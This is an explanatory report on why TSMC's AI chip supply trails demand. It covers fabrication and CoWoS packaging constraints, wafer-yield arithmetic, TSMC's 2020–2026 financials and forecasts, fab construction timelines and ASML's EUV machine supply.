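# TSMC's June 2026 warning that AI chip supply will trail demand for years

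## How advanced AI chips are made and what limits their number

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. It makes most of the processors that train and run artificial intelligence. On 4 June 2026 its chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, told shareholders in Hsinchu, Taiwan, that TSMC would be unable to meet AI-driven demand for a long time, and that it would not raise prices suddenly as memory makers had. An AI chip passes through a chain of factories and suppliers before it reaches a data center, and a shortage at any step can delay the steps that follow.

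TSMC opened in 1987 with a promise never to compete with its customers by selling chips of its own. This let companies such as Nvidia design chips without owning a chip factory, or fab. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC counted 534 customers and 12,682 products. Its fabs could process more than 17 million wafers a year. A wafer is a disc of silicon, usually 300 mm (12 inches) across, on which a fab makes many chips at once. Contract chipmakers like TSMC, called foundries, sell their capacity by the wafer.

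Customers headquartered in North America accounted for 75% of TSMC's revenue in 2025. TSMC lists its largest buyers only as "client A" and "client B". According to a Taiwan News article that user nl (2026) reposted on the industry forum SemiWiki, client A paid NT$726.9 billion in 2025, or 19% of revenue, up from 12% in 2024. The article identifies client A as Nvidia because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already said Nvidia was now TSMC's top customer. Client B, presumably Apple, paid about NT$645 billion, or roughly 17%. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, names AMD and Broadcom as the other large AI customers.

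### TSMC's share of the newest chips

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology. TSMC's N5, N3 and N2 are its 5-, 3- and 2-nanometer nodes. The next two, A16 and A14, are named in ångströms, or tenths of a nanometer. The numbers no longer measure any particular part of the chip, but each new node has transistors (the switches that do the computing) that are faster or use less power, and it usually fits more of them into the same area. "Leading edge" means the newest nodes in volume production, which are used for AI chips and expensive phones.

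TSMC's market share depends on how the market is defined. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) put it at 75% of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, with Samsung second at about 6%. TSMC's own figure for 2025 is 40%, because the company measures its share of a much larger market that includes packaging, testing and the non-memory chips that firms like Intel make for themselves.

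The first number gives a rough minimum for TSMC's share of leading-edge chips, though neither number measures that share directly. Nodes of 7 nanometers and below supplied 79% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter, according to 张's report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*. If that split holds for all of TSMC's revenue, its advanced nodes alone make up about 59% of the whole foundry market. Of the other foundries in Counterpoint's table, only Samsung (6.4%) and China's SMIC (5%) make chips that advanced. Even if all of their revenue came from such chips, TSMC would hold about 84% of the advanced market. Its true share must be higher, since both rivals also sell many older chips.

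This share covers only contract work, so it leaves out what Intel makes for its own products. It is also based on current sales, which are a poor guide to who is first with a new node. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) noted that Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometer devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC's customers did.

### From design to data center

An AI accelerator, a chip built to train or run AI models, starts as a design file. Engineers at Nvidia, AMD or Google lay out billions of transistors with design software, mostly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, and buy ready-made blocks for routine functions. TSMC lists 13 partners for such software and 37 for the blocks. The scarce input at this stage is experienced designers. A finished layout also follows the rules of one foundry's node, so a customer who finds TSMC's N3 full would have to redo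 much of the work before Samsung could make the chip.

The foundry then turns the file into masks, plates that each hold the pattern for one layer of the chip. Machines lay down a thin film on a wafer, print a pattern on the film with light, etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, and repeat. A leading-edge wafer goes through many hundreds of steps over several months. The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Blank wafers come mainly from Shin-Etsu and Sumco in Japan.

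Gases and chemicals can run short too. On TSMC's April earnings call (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), chief financial officer Wendell Huang warned that events in the Middle East would probably raise the prices of some of them. He expected no near-term disruption because TSMC buys helium and hydrogen from several regions and keeps a reserve.

Buyers are shortest of fab capacity at this stage, and a new fab takes years to build. AI accelerators also share that capacity with other products. On the same call, Wei listed phones, cars, connected devices and the base dies of high-bandwidth memory among the uses of N3. A base die is the bottom layer of the memory stacks that sit beside an AI processor, so part of the memory supply draws on the same 3-nanometer wafers as the processors.

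Next, fine needles touch the contacts of every die (a single chip, still part of the wafer) while a test machine, typically from Advantest or Teradyne, runs signals through it and records whether the die fails. A saw then cuts the wafer into separate dies. Large AI dies take longer to test than small ones, and the finished package must be tested again, so a shortage of test machines can also limit output. Missing a defect matters more than it does for ordinary chips, because one bad die can ruin a package of otherwise good, expensive parts.

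Packaging used to be a low-cost step in chipmaking, but for AI chips it is a second precision process. TSMC's main version is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". Machines set the processor dies and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very dense wiring, and then mount the assembly on a substrate, the small board that connects it to the server. HBM has to be close to the processors to deliver data quickly, which matters because an accelerator spends much of its time waiting for data.

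Three companies make HBM, namely SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Their output is also short, and memory prices have risen steeply. Ibiden and Unimicron are among the main makers of substrates, which need a special glass cloth that comes largely from one Japanese firm, Nittobo. Packaging lines are scarce as well. When asked in July 2026 about rivals entering packaging, Wei said that capacity was still short and that their arrival would help TSMC's wafer business, according to the summary in StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). This makes sense if some customers could use more TSMC wafers than the industry can currently package.

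In the last step, Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and other assemblers, most of them Taiwanese, build servers by mounting the accelerators on boards with ordinary processors (CPUs), network chips, power supplies and liquid cooling. Some of the shortages at this stage start at the fabs. Wei said in July that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, were raising the need for CPUs in data centers, and that nearly all the companies designing those CPUs were TSMC customers. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) also reported rising demand for power-management chips, which are mostly made on older nodes. Once built, the servers need data centers with enough electricity to run them.

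### From one wafer to a number of accelerators

Some arithmetic shows why AI chips use up capacity so fast. Take a die of 25 by 32 mm, or 800 mm². That is close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 26 by 33 mm, an area the industry calls one reticle. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough for 88 such dies if nothing went to waste. But the dies are rectangles and the wafer is round. A common approximation subtracts the incomplete dies along the rim, with *d* for the wafer's diameter and *S* for the die's area:

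dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S) ≈ 88 − 24 ≈ 65

(The unrounded figures are 88.4 and 23.6.)

If defects fall at random, averaging one per 10 cm² of wafer, an 8 cm² die has an e^(−0.8), or 45%, chance of having none, which leaves about 29 perfect dies and 36 flawed ones. Designers include spare circuits so that a flawed die can still be sold with the damaged part switched off. If half of the flawed dies are usable in this way, the wafer yields 47 dies in total. Many current accelerators, including Nvidia's Blackwell, join two large dies, so 47 dies make 23 accelerators, or about 22 if packaging spoils 5% of them.

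The defect rate, rescue rate and packaging loss are plausible guesses, because foundries keep the real figures secret. If no dies were rescued, the result would drop from 22 to about 13. The comparison with a phone chip depends less on these guesses. At the same defect rate, a wafer of 100 mm² phone dies yields about 580 perfect chips. The AI die is eight times as large, and a wafer yields only a twentieth as many perfect ones.

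The interposers are made on separate wafers. Since 2024, TSMC has made CoWoS packages with an area of 3.5 reticles, about 3,000 mm², or a square with 55 mm sides. Fifteen squares of that size fit on a 300 mm wafer. A million accelerators would take roughly 45,000 wafers for the processors and, after the same 5% loss, 70,000 for the interposers.

Zeng reported in March 2026 that TSMC had raised its monthly capacity targets to 165,000 wafers for N3, its 3-nanometer process, and 125,000 for CoWoS packaging. On these assumptions, a million accelerators built on N3 would use 27% of the monthly N3 target and 56% of the monthly CoWoS target. This suggests that extra N3 wafers alone would not be enough. Packaging may not always be the tighter limit, though, because N3 wafers are also used for phones and many other products, while CoWoS goes mostly to AI chips.

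Packages are also growing. TSMC planned to finish qualifying a 5.5-reticle version in 2026, and only about ten of those fit on a wafer. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reported that Wei said in October that five-reticle packages were already in volume production. The same packaging line now turns out fewer accelerators, but not necessarily less computing power, because each bigger package holds more computing power and memory.

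### What TSMC's accounts show

Capital spending is the money a company puts into fabs, clean rooms and machines in a year. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, Huang gave a range of $60 billion to $64 billion for 2026, with 70% to 80% planned for advanced nodes and 10% to 20% for packaging, testing, mask making and similar work.

Utilisation is the share of a fab's capacity in use. It affects profit because the machines cost nearly as much idle as busy. A full fab also has no spare capacity for a customer who suddenly wants more chips. Counterpoint Research described N3 as fully used in the third quarter of 2026.

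Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product. TSMC's reached 67.7% in the second quarter, which Huang said was mainly due to lower costs and higher utilisation. It fell to 66.4% in the third quarter. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributed the fall to larger shipments of 2-nanometer chips, since a new node is less profitable until its output and yield improve.

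In July, TSMC forecast third-quarter revenue of $44.6 billion to $45.8 billion, and actual revenue was $46.72 billion, according to *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026). Because TSMC can sell nearly every leading-edge wafer it makes, its revenue forecast is largely a forecast of its output.

The table covers the first three quarters of 2026. Figures for the first two quarters come from TSMC's April and July calls, and those for the third come from Nordqvist and 张. Shares by node are percentages of wafer revenue, while shares by use are percentages of total revenue.

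| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (US$ billion) | 35.9 | 40.2 | 46.7 |
| Gross margin | 66.2% | 67.7% | 66.4% |
| 2-nanometer | – | 3% | 8% |
| 3-nanometer | 25% | 30% | 33% |
| 5-nanometer | 36% | 33% | 28% |
| 7-nanometer | 13% | 11% | 10% |
| High-performance computing | 61% | 66% | 68% |
| Smartphones | 26% | 22% | 21% |

AI chips fall into more than one of these rows. TSMC's 5-nanometer generation includes the 4-nanometer variants used for Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI300 accelerators, according to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*. Nvidia's next platform, Rubin, is shifting more of this production to the 3-nanometer generation (N3). TrendForce's *TSMC's 3nm Reportedly to Overtake 5nm as Top Revenue Node in 2H26* (2026) cited analysts who expected 3-nanometer revenue to pass 5-nanometer revenue in the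 second half of the year, and it did so in the third quarter.

TSMC's high-performance computing category includes PCs, game consoles and network base stations as well as AI servers. It grew from 58% of revenue in 2025 to 68% in the third quarter of 2026. Its quarterly revenue rose from about $21.9 billion in the first quarter to $31.8 billion in the third, which was roughly nine-tenths of TSMC's growth over those two quarters. PCs are unlikely to explain much of that, since TSMC had expected PC shipments to fall in 2026. AI accounted for almost all of TSMC's growth without reducing smartphone revenue, which rose slightly from about $9.3 billion to $9.8 billion.

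## From the pandemic chip shortage to the AI shortage, 2020 to January 2026

In 2021 TSMC could not fill all its orders. In 2023 it did not have enough orders to keep its fabs full, and in 2025 it was short of capacity again because of AI. The pandemic shortage is the nearest precedent for a chip shortage ending in excess capacity. It probably also made the AI shortage worse, because TSMC held its spending down for two years after orders fell, and a new fab takes two to three years to build.

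### The pandemic shortage and the $100 billion plan

When the pandemic began in early 2020, carmakers cut their chip orders because they expected sales to collapse. People working and studying at home were buying laptops and games consoles, and the makers of those products took up much of the fab capacity. Car sales then recovered sooner than carmakers had planned. By early 2021, General Motors and Ford were cutting production because they could not get enough chips.

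On 15 April 2021 Wei, then chief executive but not yet chairman, told analysts that the shortage would last through 2021 and perhaps into 2022 (BNN Bloomberg, 2021). TSMC raised its planned capital spending for the year to about $30 billion. According to the trade site Supply Chain Dive, this began a plan to invest $100 billion in capacity over three years.

The money could not add much output quickly, because TSMC first had to buy land, build fabs and install machines. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Expects Chip Shortages Into 2022, Ups CapEx to $30 Billion* reported that the existing fabs were running at "over 100% utilization", meaning above their rated capacity, and still could not meet demand. TSMC expected a tangible improvement only in 2023.

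On TSMC's July call, *Q2 2021 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2021), Wendell Huang said he expected customers and their suppliers to build up larger stocks than usual for the season because Covid-19 and geopolitical tension had made them worry about supply. Part of the demand TSMC saw therefore came from companies ordering more than they immediately needed, and it would end once they had built up their stocks. Wei allowed for this when he said the short-term imbalance "may or may not persist", though he still expected capacity to stay tight into 2022. He also said TSMC was "firming up our wafer pricing" to cover rising costs.

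Wei said a finished chip took at least six months to reach a carmaker because it passed through several tiers of suppliers. TSMC moved capacity from other products to microcontrollers, the small chips that run functions such as brakes and windows, and planned to make nearly 60% more of them in 2021 than in 2020. Demand signals travel slowly through a supply chain that long, so a chipmaker can keep raising output for months after the final buyers have enough.

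### Orders fall in 2022 and 2023

Wei's forecast of a tight 2022 held for about half the year. In July 2022 he said customers had begun to reduce their inventories but their demand still exceeded what TSMC could supply that year, according to excerpts from the call on the financial site CapEdge. But demand was already weakening. TSMC later wrote that purchases tied to remote work and study fell in the second half of 2022 as countries reopened.

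Three months after the July call, Wei said in TSMC's *Q3 2022 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2022) that utilisation of the 7-nanometer generation (N7 and its variant N6) would drop starting in the fourth quarter, because phone and PC sales were weak and some customers had delayed new products. He expected utilisation to recover in the second half of 2023, and 2023 as a whole "to be a growth year for TSMC". Huang cut capital spending for 2022 to about $36 billion, from a planned $40 billion to $44 billion. He attributed about half of the cut to the weaker outlook and half to late deliveries of machines.

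The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in *TSMC Says They Will Sidestep The Recession* that 7-nanometer utilisation fell to about 83% in the last quarter of 2022, assuming the fabs had been full one quarter earlier.

TSMC then lowered its forecast for 2023. By the spring, it no longer expected a "growth year" but a decline in revenue in the low to mid single digits. In July, in TSMC's *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), Wei forecast a fall of around 10%, which he blamed on a weak world economy and a slow recovery in China. He agreed when an analyst asked whether almost every use of chips except AI would be weak in the second half.

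The final figures, which TSMC (2024) published the following January, were slightly better than that. The table compares them with 2022. The 2022 figure for capital spending is rounded.

| | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (US$ billion) | 75.9 | 69.3 | −8.7% |
| Wafers shipped (million, 12-inch equivalent) | 15.3 | 12.0 | −21% |
| Gross margin | 59.6% | 54.4% | −5.2 points |
| 7-nanometer share of wafer revenue | 27% | 19% | −8 points |
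| 5-nanometer share of wafer revenue | 26% | 33% | +7 points |
| Capital spending (US$ billion) | 36 | 30.5 | −15% |

Wafer shipments fell more than twice as steeply as revenue. TSMC was selling a larger share of its newest and most expensive wafers, so its average revenue per wafer rose about 16%, from roughly $4,970 to $5,770. TSMC did not publish its overall utilisation, but based on shipments, its fabs cannot have run much above 79% of capacity on average in 2023, because they had been able to make 15.3 million wafers in 2022 and TSMC was still adding capacity.

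The excess was uneven. Assuming wafer sales made up a steady share of revenue, 7-nanometer sales fell by more than a third in 2023, while 5-nanometer sales rose by about a sixth. The recovery that Wei had forecast for 7-nanometer chips did not come. Their share of wafer revenue fell from 23% in the second quarter of 2023 to 16% in the third and 17% in the fourth.

So the pandemic shortage ended because orders fell, not because of new fabs. Orders fell at about the time TSMC had expected its new capacity to start making a difference. TSMC still carried out almost all of its $100 billion plan. Huang said in January 2026 that capital spending had totaled $167 billion over the previous five years and $101 billion over the previous three. That leaves $66 billion for 2021 and 2022, and adding the $30.5 billion spent in 2023 gives about $96 billion.

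This was a mild slump for TSMC, whose gross profit was still more than half of its revenue, but it made the company cautious. In January 2023 TSMC budgeted $32 billion to $36 billion for capital spending that year, and it spent less than the bottom of that range. Its quarterly spending fell from $9.9 billion at the start of 2023 to $5.2 billion at the end. In 2024 it spent $29.8 billion, slightly less than in 2023.

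### The packaging shortage of 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while TSMC's orders were falling. Within months, technology companies were competing to buy Nvidia's accelerators. TSMC made the accelerators' processors on its 5-nanometer generation and packaged them with CoWoS.

By July 2023, customers were waiting for capacity. Wei told analysts that TSMC had no problem making the wafers, and the slump probably helps explain why. The shortage was in packaging, where he said it was "very hard to fulfill 100% of what customers needed". CoWoS packaging had been a small business, and TSMC planned to double its capacity in 2024. Wei expected the shortage to ease "probably towards the end of" 2024.

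AI was still too small to make up for the weakness elsewhere. TSMC said AI processors for servers made up about 6% of its revenue, and expected them to grow by nearly 50% a year and reach a low-teens percentage of revenue within five years. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, warned that the "short-term frenzy" could not be projected into the long term, and said TSMC could not tell whether the sudden demand would continue or flatten out in 2024. This was a reasonable worry after the pandemic boom, but it meant that TSMC was planning its fabs around a much smaller AI business than the one that followed.

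Wei's date for relief then moved back repeatedly:

- In January 2024, he said that TSMC was doubling its packaging output that year and it was "still not enough". He now expected the shortage to last into 2025, according to Insider Monkey's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (NYSE:TSM) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*. His forecast of relief by late 2024 had lasted six months.
- In July 2024, he expected supply to stay very tight through 2025. "I hope it can be eased in 2026", he said, as quoted in Constellation Research's *TSMC's Q2*. This was also too early, because in January 2026 he was still describing capacity as very tight.

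According to a post on the hardware site TechPowerUp, TSMC said in October 2024 that CoWoS capacity would double in both 2024 and 2025, to four times its 2023 level, and that demand would still exceed it. TSMC was adding packaging capacity at least as fast as it had promised in July 2023, which suggests that Wei's forecasts failed mainly because demand was higher than he expected. In 2022 TSMC had made the opposite error, expecting growth when orders fell.

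TSMC's AI revenue grew faster than it had forecast. AI chips made up six percent of its 2023 revenue, or about $4 billion. TSMC later put AI accelerators at a "high-teens" percentage of its 2025 revenue, or roughly $22 billion. That share already exceeded its forecast for 2028. AI revenue had grown about fivefold in two years, although the comparison is inexact because the 2023 figure also included some CPUs used for AI.

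### The shortage spreads to wafers in 2025

Making four times as many packages of the same size would take about four times as many processor wafers. Packaging capacity could double in a year, but a new fab could not be ready that quickly. The spare wafer capacity of 2023 eventually ran out.

Wei confirmed this on 16 October 2025, in TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025). He said "frontend and backend capacity is very tight" for everything related to AI. The front end is wafer production, and the back end is mainly packaging and testing. In July 2023 he had described only packaging as short.

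N3 capacity was especially tight because AI chips were moving to N3 while phones still used it. N3's share of TSMC's wafer revenue rose from 6% in 2023 to 23% in the third quarter of 2025. Laura Chen, an analyst at Citigroup, asked whether TSMC would add N3 capacity in 2026. Wei replied that the company would keep shifting capacity between N5 and N3, and that the new buildings were for N2. At that point, TSMC planned to get more N3 wafers mostly by converting older lines.

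JPMorgan analyst Gokul Hariharan pointed to a possible cause of the shortage. He said TSMC's revenue had grown by about 50% since its previous peak in 2022, while its capital spending had grown by only about 10%. Huang replied that revenue should grow faster than spending if the company was doing its job well. He was right from an investor's point of view, because TSMC was earning more from each dollar it invested, but the slower growth in spending also left little spare capacity when customers' orders jumped.

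The timing fits Hariharan's point. TSMC spent less in both 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, and fabs it began in those two years would have started producing between 2025 and 2027. It is hard to say how many more AI chips higher spending would have produced, since some of the money would have gone to older nodes or to fabs abroad. By the middle of 2023, TSMC's wafer volume had fallen by a fifth, so it had little reason to build faster.

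Early in 2025, TSMC had forecast that its revenue from AI accelerators would grow by a mid-40s percentage a year from 2024 to 2029. On the October call, Wei said that growth looked a little better than that, called the latest numbers "insane" and promised an update early in 2026. Another analyst, Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs, said the number of tokens (the pieces of text that AI models process) was rising much faster than TSMC's forecast and asked whether the gap would keep widening. Wei replied that each new generation of chips could handle more tokens, so the number of wafers did not have to rise at the same pace.

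TSMC raised the low end of its range for 2025 capital spending from $38 billion to $40 billion and kept the high end at $42 billion. When Hariharan asked about the following years, Huang said that for a company of TSMC's size, spending was "unlikely to suddenly grow up significantly in any given year".

### The forecasts of January 2026

Three months later, in TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held on 15 January, Huang set a range of $52 billion to $56 billion for 2026 spending, 27% to 37% more than the $40.9 billion TSMC spent in 2025. He said spending over the next three years would be "significantly higher" than the $101 billion of the past three, but would not give a figure.

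The extra money buys less capacity than these percentages suggest. Huang said that N2 capacity cost substantially more to build than the same amount of N3 capacity, and that A14 capacity would cost more still.

TSMC's revenue grew 35.9% to $122 billion in 2025, and Wei forecast growth of close to 30% in 2026, which implied about $159 billion. The forecast proved too cautious. TSMC took in $122.8 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, so fourth-quarter revenue would have to fall by more than a fifth from the third quarter for the year to end at $159 billion.

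The larger change was in the long-term forecast. TSMC now expected AI accelerator revenue to grow at a rate approaching the mid-to-high 50s percent a year from 2024 to 2029. This is a compound rate, which means that each year's growth is calculated on the previous year's larger total. Revenue that starts at 100 and grows by 55% a year develops as follows:

100 → 155 → 240 → 372 → 577 → 895

If AI accelerator revenue in 2024 is set at 100, growth of 59% a year would bring it to 1,016 in 2029. TSMC was therefore forecasting that revenue in 2029 would be about nine to ten times as high as in 2024. At 45% a year, in line with the older forecast, it would have been 6.4 times as high. Adding 10 to 14 percentage points to the yearly rate raises the result for 2029 by 40% to 60%.

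TSMC's revenue in 2024 was about $90 billion, and Hariharan had put the AI share that year in the mid-teens. At 15%, AI revenue would have been roughly $13.5 billion, and it would grow to between $120 billion and $137 billion in 2029. The upper figure is more than TSMC's entire revenue in 2025.

TSMC also expected its total revenue to grow by nearly 25% a year over the same period, tripling it to about $274 billion. AI accelerators would then account for 44% to 50% of it. Revenue from everything else TSMC makes would also have to roughly double, so TSMC was not assuming that AI would simply take over capacity from phones and PCs.

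TSMC would need less than nine times the wafers to earn nine times the revenue, because wafers from each new node sell at a higher price. If revenue per AI wafer rose by 10% a year, which is only an assumption, TSMC would need about six times as many AI wafers in 2029 as in 2024. On the same rough figures, AI accelerator revenue grew by about 60% in the first year, 2025, which is consistent with the new forecast.

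Wei said he was "very nervous" about investing so much and had spent months asking cloud companies whether their demand was real. They told him TSMC's chips were the bottleneck and they had begun arranging electricity for their data centers five or six years earlier. When Hariharan asked how long the boom could last, Wei said AI demand looked "endless" to him, but he did not know whether the chip industry could have three, four or five good years in a row.

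Brett Simpson of Arete Research asked whether the higher spending could bring supply and demand closer to balance in 2027. Wei said it would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027, because a fab takes two to three years to build. The money was for supply in 2028 and 2029, and he said of that period, "we hope it's a time that the gap will be narrow". In July 2023 he had expected relief within about a year and a half. In January 2026 he hoped for a narrower gap in two to three years, and did not predict that supply would catch up.

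Until then, TSMC would have to rely on its existing fabs. It was trying to make them more productive and was converting N5 lines to N3 where it could. It was also bringing forward the schedules of fabs under construction in Taiwan and Arizona.

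## April 2026: why new capacity takes years

TSMC held its next earnings call on 16 April 2026, seven weeks before the shareholders' meeting. Demand had risen again since January. Wei now expected revenue to grow by more than 30% in 2026, and Huang expected spending near the top of the range he had set in January. When Hariharan asked how long supply would stay short, Wei said that a new fab takes two to three years to build. He later added that "it takes another one to two years to ramp it up". Ramping up a fab means raising its output from the first wafers for sale to full capacity.

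He gave the second figure when Hariharan asked about Terafab, Elon Musk's plan for a chip factory, and a commentator on SemiWiki took it as advice to Musk. TSMC faces the same delays. If it had broken ground on the day of the call, it would have finished the fab between April 2028 and April 2029, too late to supply customers in 2026 or 2027. The fab would reach full output between April 2029 (two years to build plus one to ramp up) and April 2031 (three plus two).

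Wei gave a longer figure on TSMC's July call, saying that A14 needed five to seven years. That figure includes developing a new node's process, while the April figures are for a company building another fab for a node it already runs.

### From empty land to full output

Most of TSMC's fabs in Taiwan are in science parks, where the government leases land to companies. A new site needs an environmental review and a guaranteed supply of water and electricity. Arranging these may take months inside an existing park, but years if the government first has to enlarge the park. In October 2023 TSMC dropped a plan to build at Longtan in northern Taiwan after residents opposed expanding the park there. Wei did not say when his two to three years begin, but they probably exclude the time needed to secure a site.

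The building and its clean room take roughly a year to a year and a half. Contractors pour foundations heavy enough to protect the machines from vibration, then install filters, pipes and power lines. Specialists in this work include United Integrated Services and Marketech in Taiwan and Exyte in Germany. In April Hariharan said that clean-room space seemed to be one of TSMC's constraints, and asked whether the company would build more in advance. Wei replied only that TSMC was working with builders and equipment makers to bring its schedule forward. There is a good case for building early, because machines account for most of the cost of a leading-edge fab, and an empty clean room is therefore a fairly cheap way to shorten the next expansion by a year.

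Installing the machines takes another six months to a year, and crews can start in one part of the building while other crews finish the rest. ASML supplies the lithography machines. Applied Materials and Lam Research make many of the machines that deposit and etch films, Tokyo Electron makes those that coat wafers with light-sensitive material, and KLA makes inspection equipment. A production line needs all of these, so one late delivery can leave other expensive machines idle.

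Engineers then have to qualify the fab, which means proving that it makes working, durable chips to the same standard as TSMC's other fabs. They run test wafers, then customers' designs, and test the finished chips under heat and stress. Six months is quick for this stage because a leading-edge wafer takes several months to make. If engineers change an early step, they may wait months to see the effect on a finished chip.

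TSMC's projects fit Wei's figures if measured from groundbreaking to the start of volume production. The company broke ground on Fab 18, its first 5-nanometer site in Tainan, in January 2018. It began moving in machines about a year later and started volume production in the first half of 2020, a little over two years after groundbreaking. Its first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, took 32 months, from April 2022 to December 2024.

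During the ramp, TSMC adds machines and also raises the yield, the share of dies that work, which matters a great deal for large AI dies. In the earlier example of an 800 mm² die, one defect per 10 cm² left 29 perfect dies on a wafer. With twice as many defects, the chance that a die has none drops from 45% to 20%, leaving 13 perfect dies. A new fab can therefore process its full number of wafers and still deliver fewer than half as many perfect AI dies as a mature one.

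TSMC is currently ramping N2, which entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025 at two sites, Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. N2's share of wafer revenue more than doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. According to 张's transcript of the October call, Wei expected the N2 family's annual capacity to more than double in 2027. A new N3 fab should ramp faster than N2 because TSMC has been making N3 chips since late 2022 and has already found most of the causes of defects.

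### The wait for lithography machines

ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines arrive more than a year after a customer orders them, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. TSMC therefore has to order them at about the time it starts building a fab, well before it can know how strong demand will be when the fab opens.

Overclock3D's *ASML targets 25%+ increase in EUV machine shipments* reported that ASML shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025. In July 2026, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard "low-NA" EUV machines that year. It planned to increase that capacity by 30% for 2027 and was studying a further 30% increase for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* estimated that this would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. ASML planned the same percentage increases for its immersion machines, an older type that prints the less demanding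 layers. It also makes a newer "high-NA" EUV machine that prints finer patterns, but TSMC does not intend to use it until 2030.

A fab making 30,000 N3 wafers a month would need roughly eight or nine EUV machines, assuming each wafer passes through a machine 20 times and each machine averages 100 wafers an hour, day and night. The fab would need 600,000 exposures a month, and each machine could do about 73,000. At that rate, ASML's entire output for 2026 would equip about eight such fabs, and the 20 extra machines planned for 2027 would equip two or three more.

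TSMC competes for these machines with Samsung, Intel and the makers of memory chips. The memory makers supply the memory for TSMC's customers' accelerators, and they too want to expand because of the AI boom. Wccftech's *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time* reported that memory makers' orders had overtaken those for logic chips, the category that includes processors.

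Like its customers, ASML would need years to put up new buildings. It planned to expand without any new clean rooms, according to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Instead, it was shortening its tests and using research clean-room space for production, according to The Next Web. By October, ASML was saying that its planned capacity would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, according to Nordqvist's *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (2026). MarketWatch's *Chip bellwether ASML says customers are already asking to place orders* (2026) reported that customers were already interested in placing orders for 2030.

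TSMC's executives sounded calmer. When Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley asked in April whether the supply of EUV machines was a problem, Wei said TSMC was "very happy" with its suppliers' support so far. Huang said in July that he foresaw no bottlenecks to the expansion plans, because TSMC prepares capacity with its suppliers well in advance. In October he conceded that equipment was in tight supply but repeated that TSMC plans ahead. ASML and TSMC can both be right, because a chipmaker that reserved its machines early can still receive them on time, while one that decides late to build more has to queue. The machine shortage is probably less of a threat to the fabs TSMC has announced than to any attempt to add more for 2027 or 2028.

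### Three fabs for an older node

In April Wei also announced a break with TSMC's usual practice of setting a target capacity for each node and adding nothing once it gets there. The practice makes sense when phones drive demand, because phone makers soon move to the next node, freeing capacity for other customers. An extra fab would open just as the main buyers were leaving. The 7-nanometer slump of 2023 showed how quickly orders for an older node can fall.

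Wei said TSMC would equip three more fabs for N3, even though the node had reached its target. Six months earlier, he had planned to rely on converted lines instead. When Haas Liu of Bank of America asked what had changed, Wei said the demand came from AI and high-performance computing. AI chips moved to N3 later than phone chips did, so the node's busiest years may come well after its launch. Huang also expected N3's gross margin to pass the company average in the second half of 2026, and said that margins on a node are generally very high once its machines have fully depreciated. But the new fabs will need new machines, and their cost will reduce profit for several years.

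The table sets out the dates Wei gave in April. The last column adds his one to two years for the ramp.

| N3 fab | Start of volume production | Months after the April call | Full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 | 9–15 | Early 2028 to mid-2029 |
| Arizona, second fab | Second half of 2027 | 15–21 | Mid-2028 to end of 2029 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second fab | 2028 | 21–33 | Early 2029 to end of 2030 |

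The Tainan and Arizona fabs will start production well within the two to three years that Wei called unavoidable, because TSMC began building both long before April. Tom's Hardware noted that TSMC had been building the Tainan fab for some time and disclosed only in April which chips it would make. TSMC had already finished construction of the Arizona fab, which it began in late 2022 and intended for 3-nanometer chips from the start. Production there will start more than four and a half years after groundbreaking, partly because of the obstacles to building in the United States.

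TSMC originally planned its second Kumamoto fab for less advanced chips and began work on it in 2025. Upgrading the plan to N3 required permission from Taiwan's government, which approved the change, according to Focus Taiwan. Production in 2028 would come two to three years after construction started, consistent with Wei's rule.

In April, TSMC repurposed a building it had already planned in Kumamoto, and it may have done the same in Tainan. This was the quickest way to get more N3 wafers, but it adds less than three whole fabs to the total capacity TSMC had planned. Wei gave no capacity figures for any of the three.

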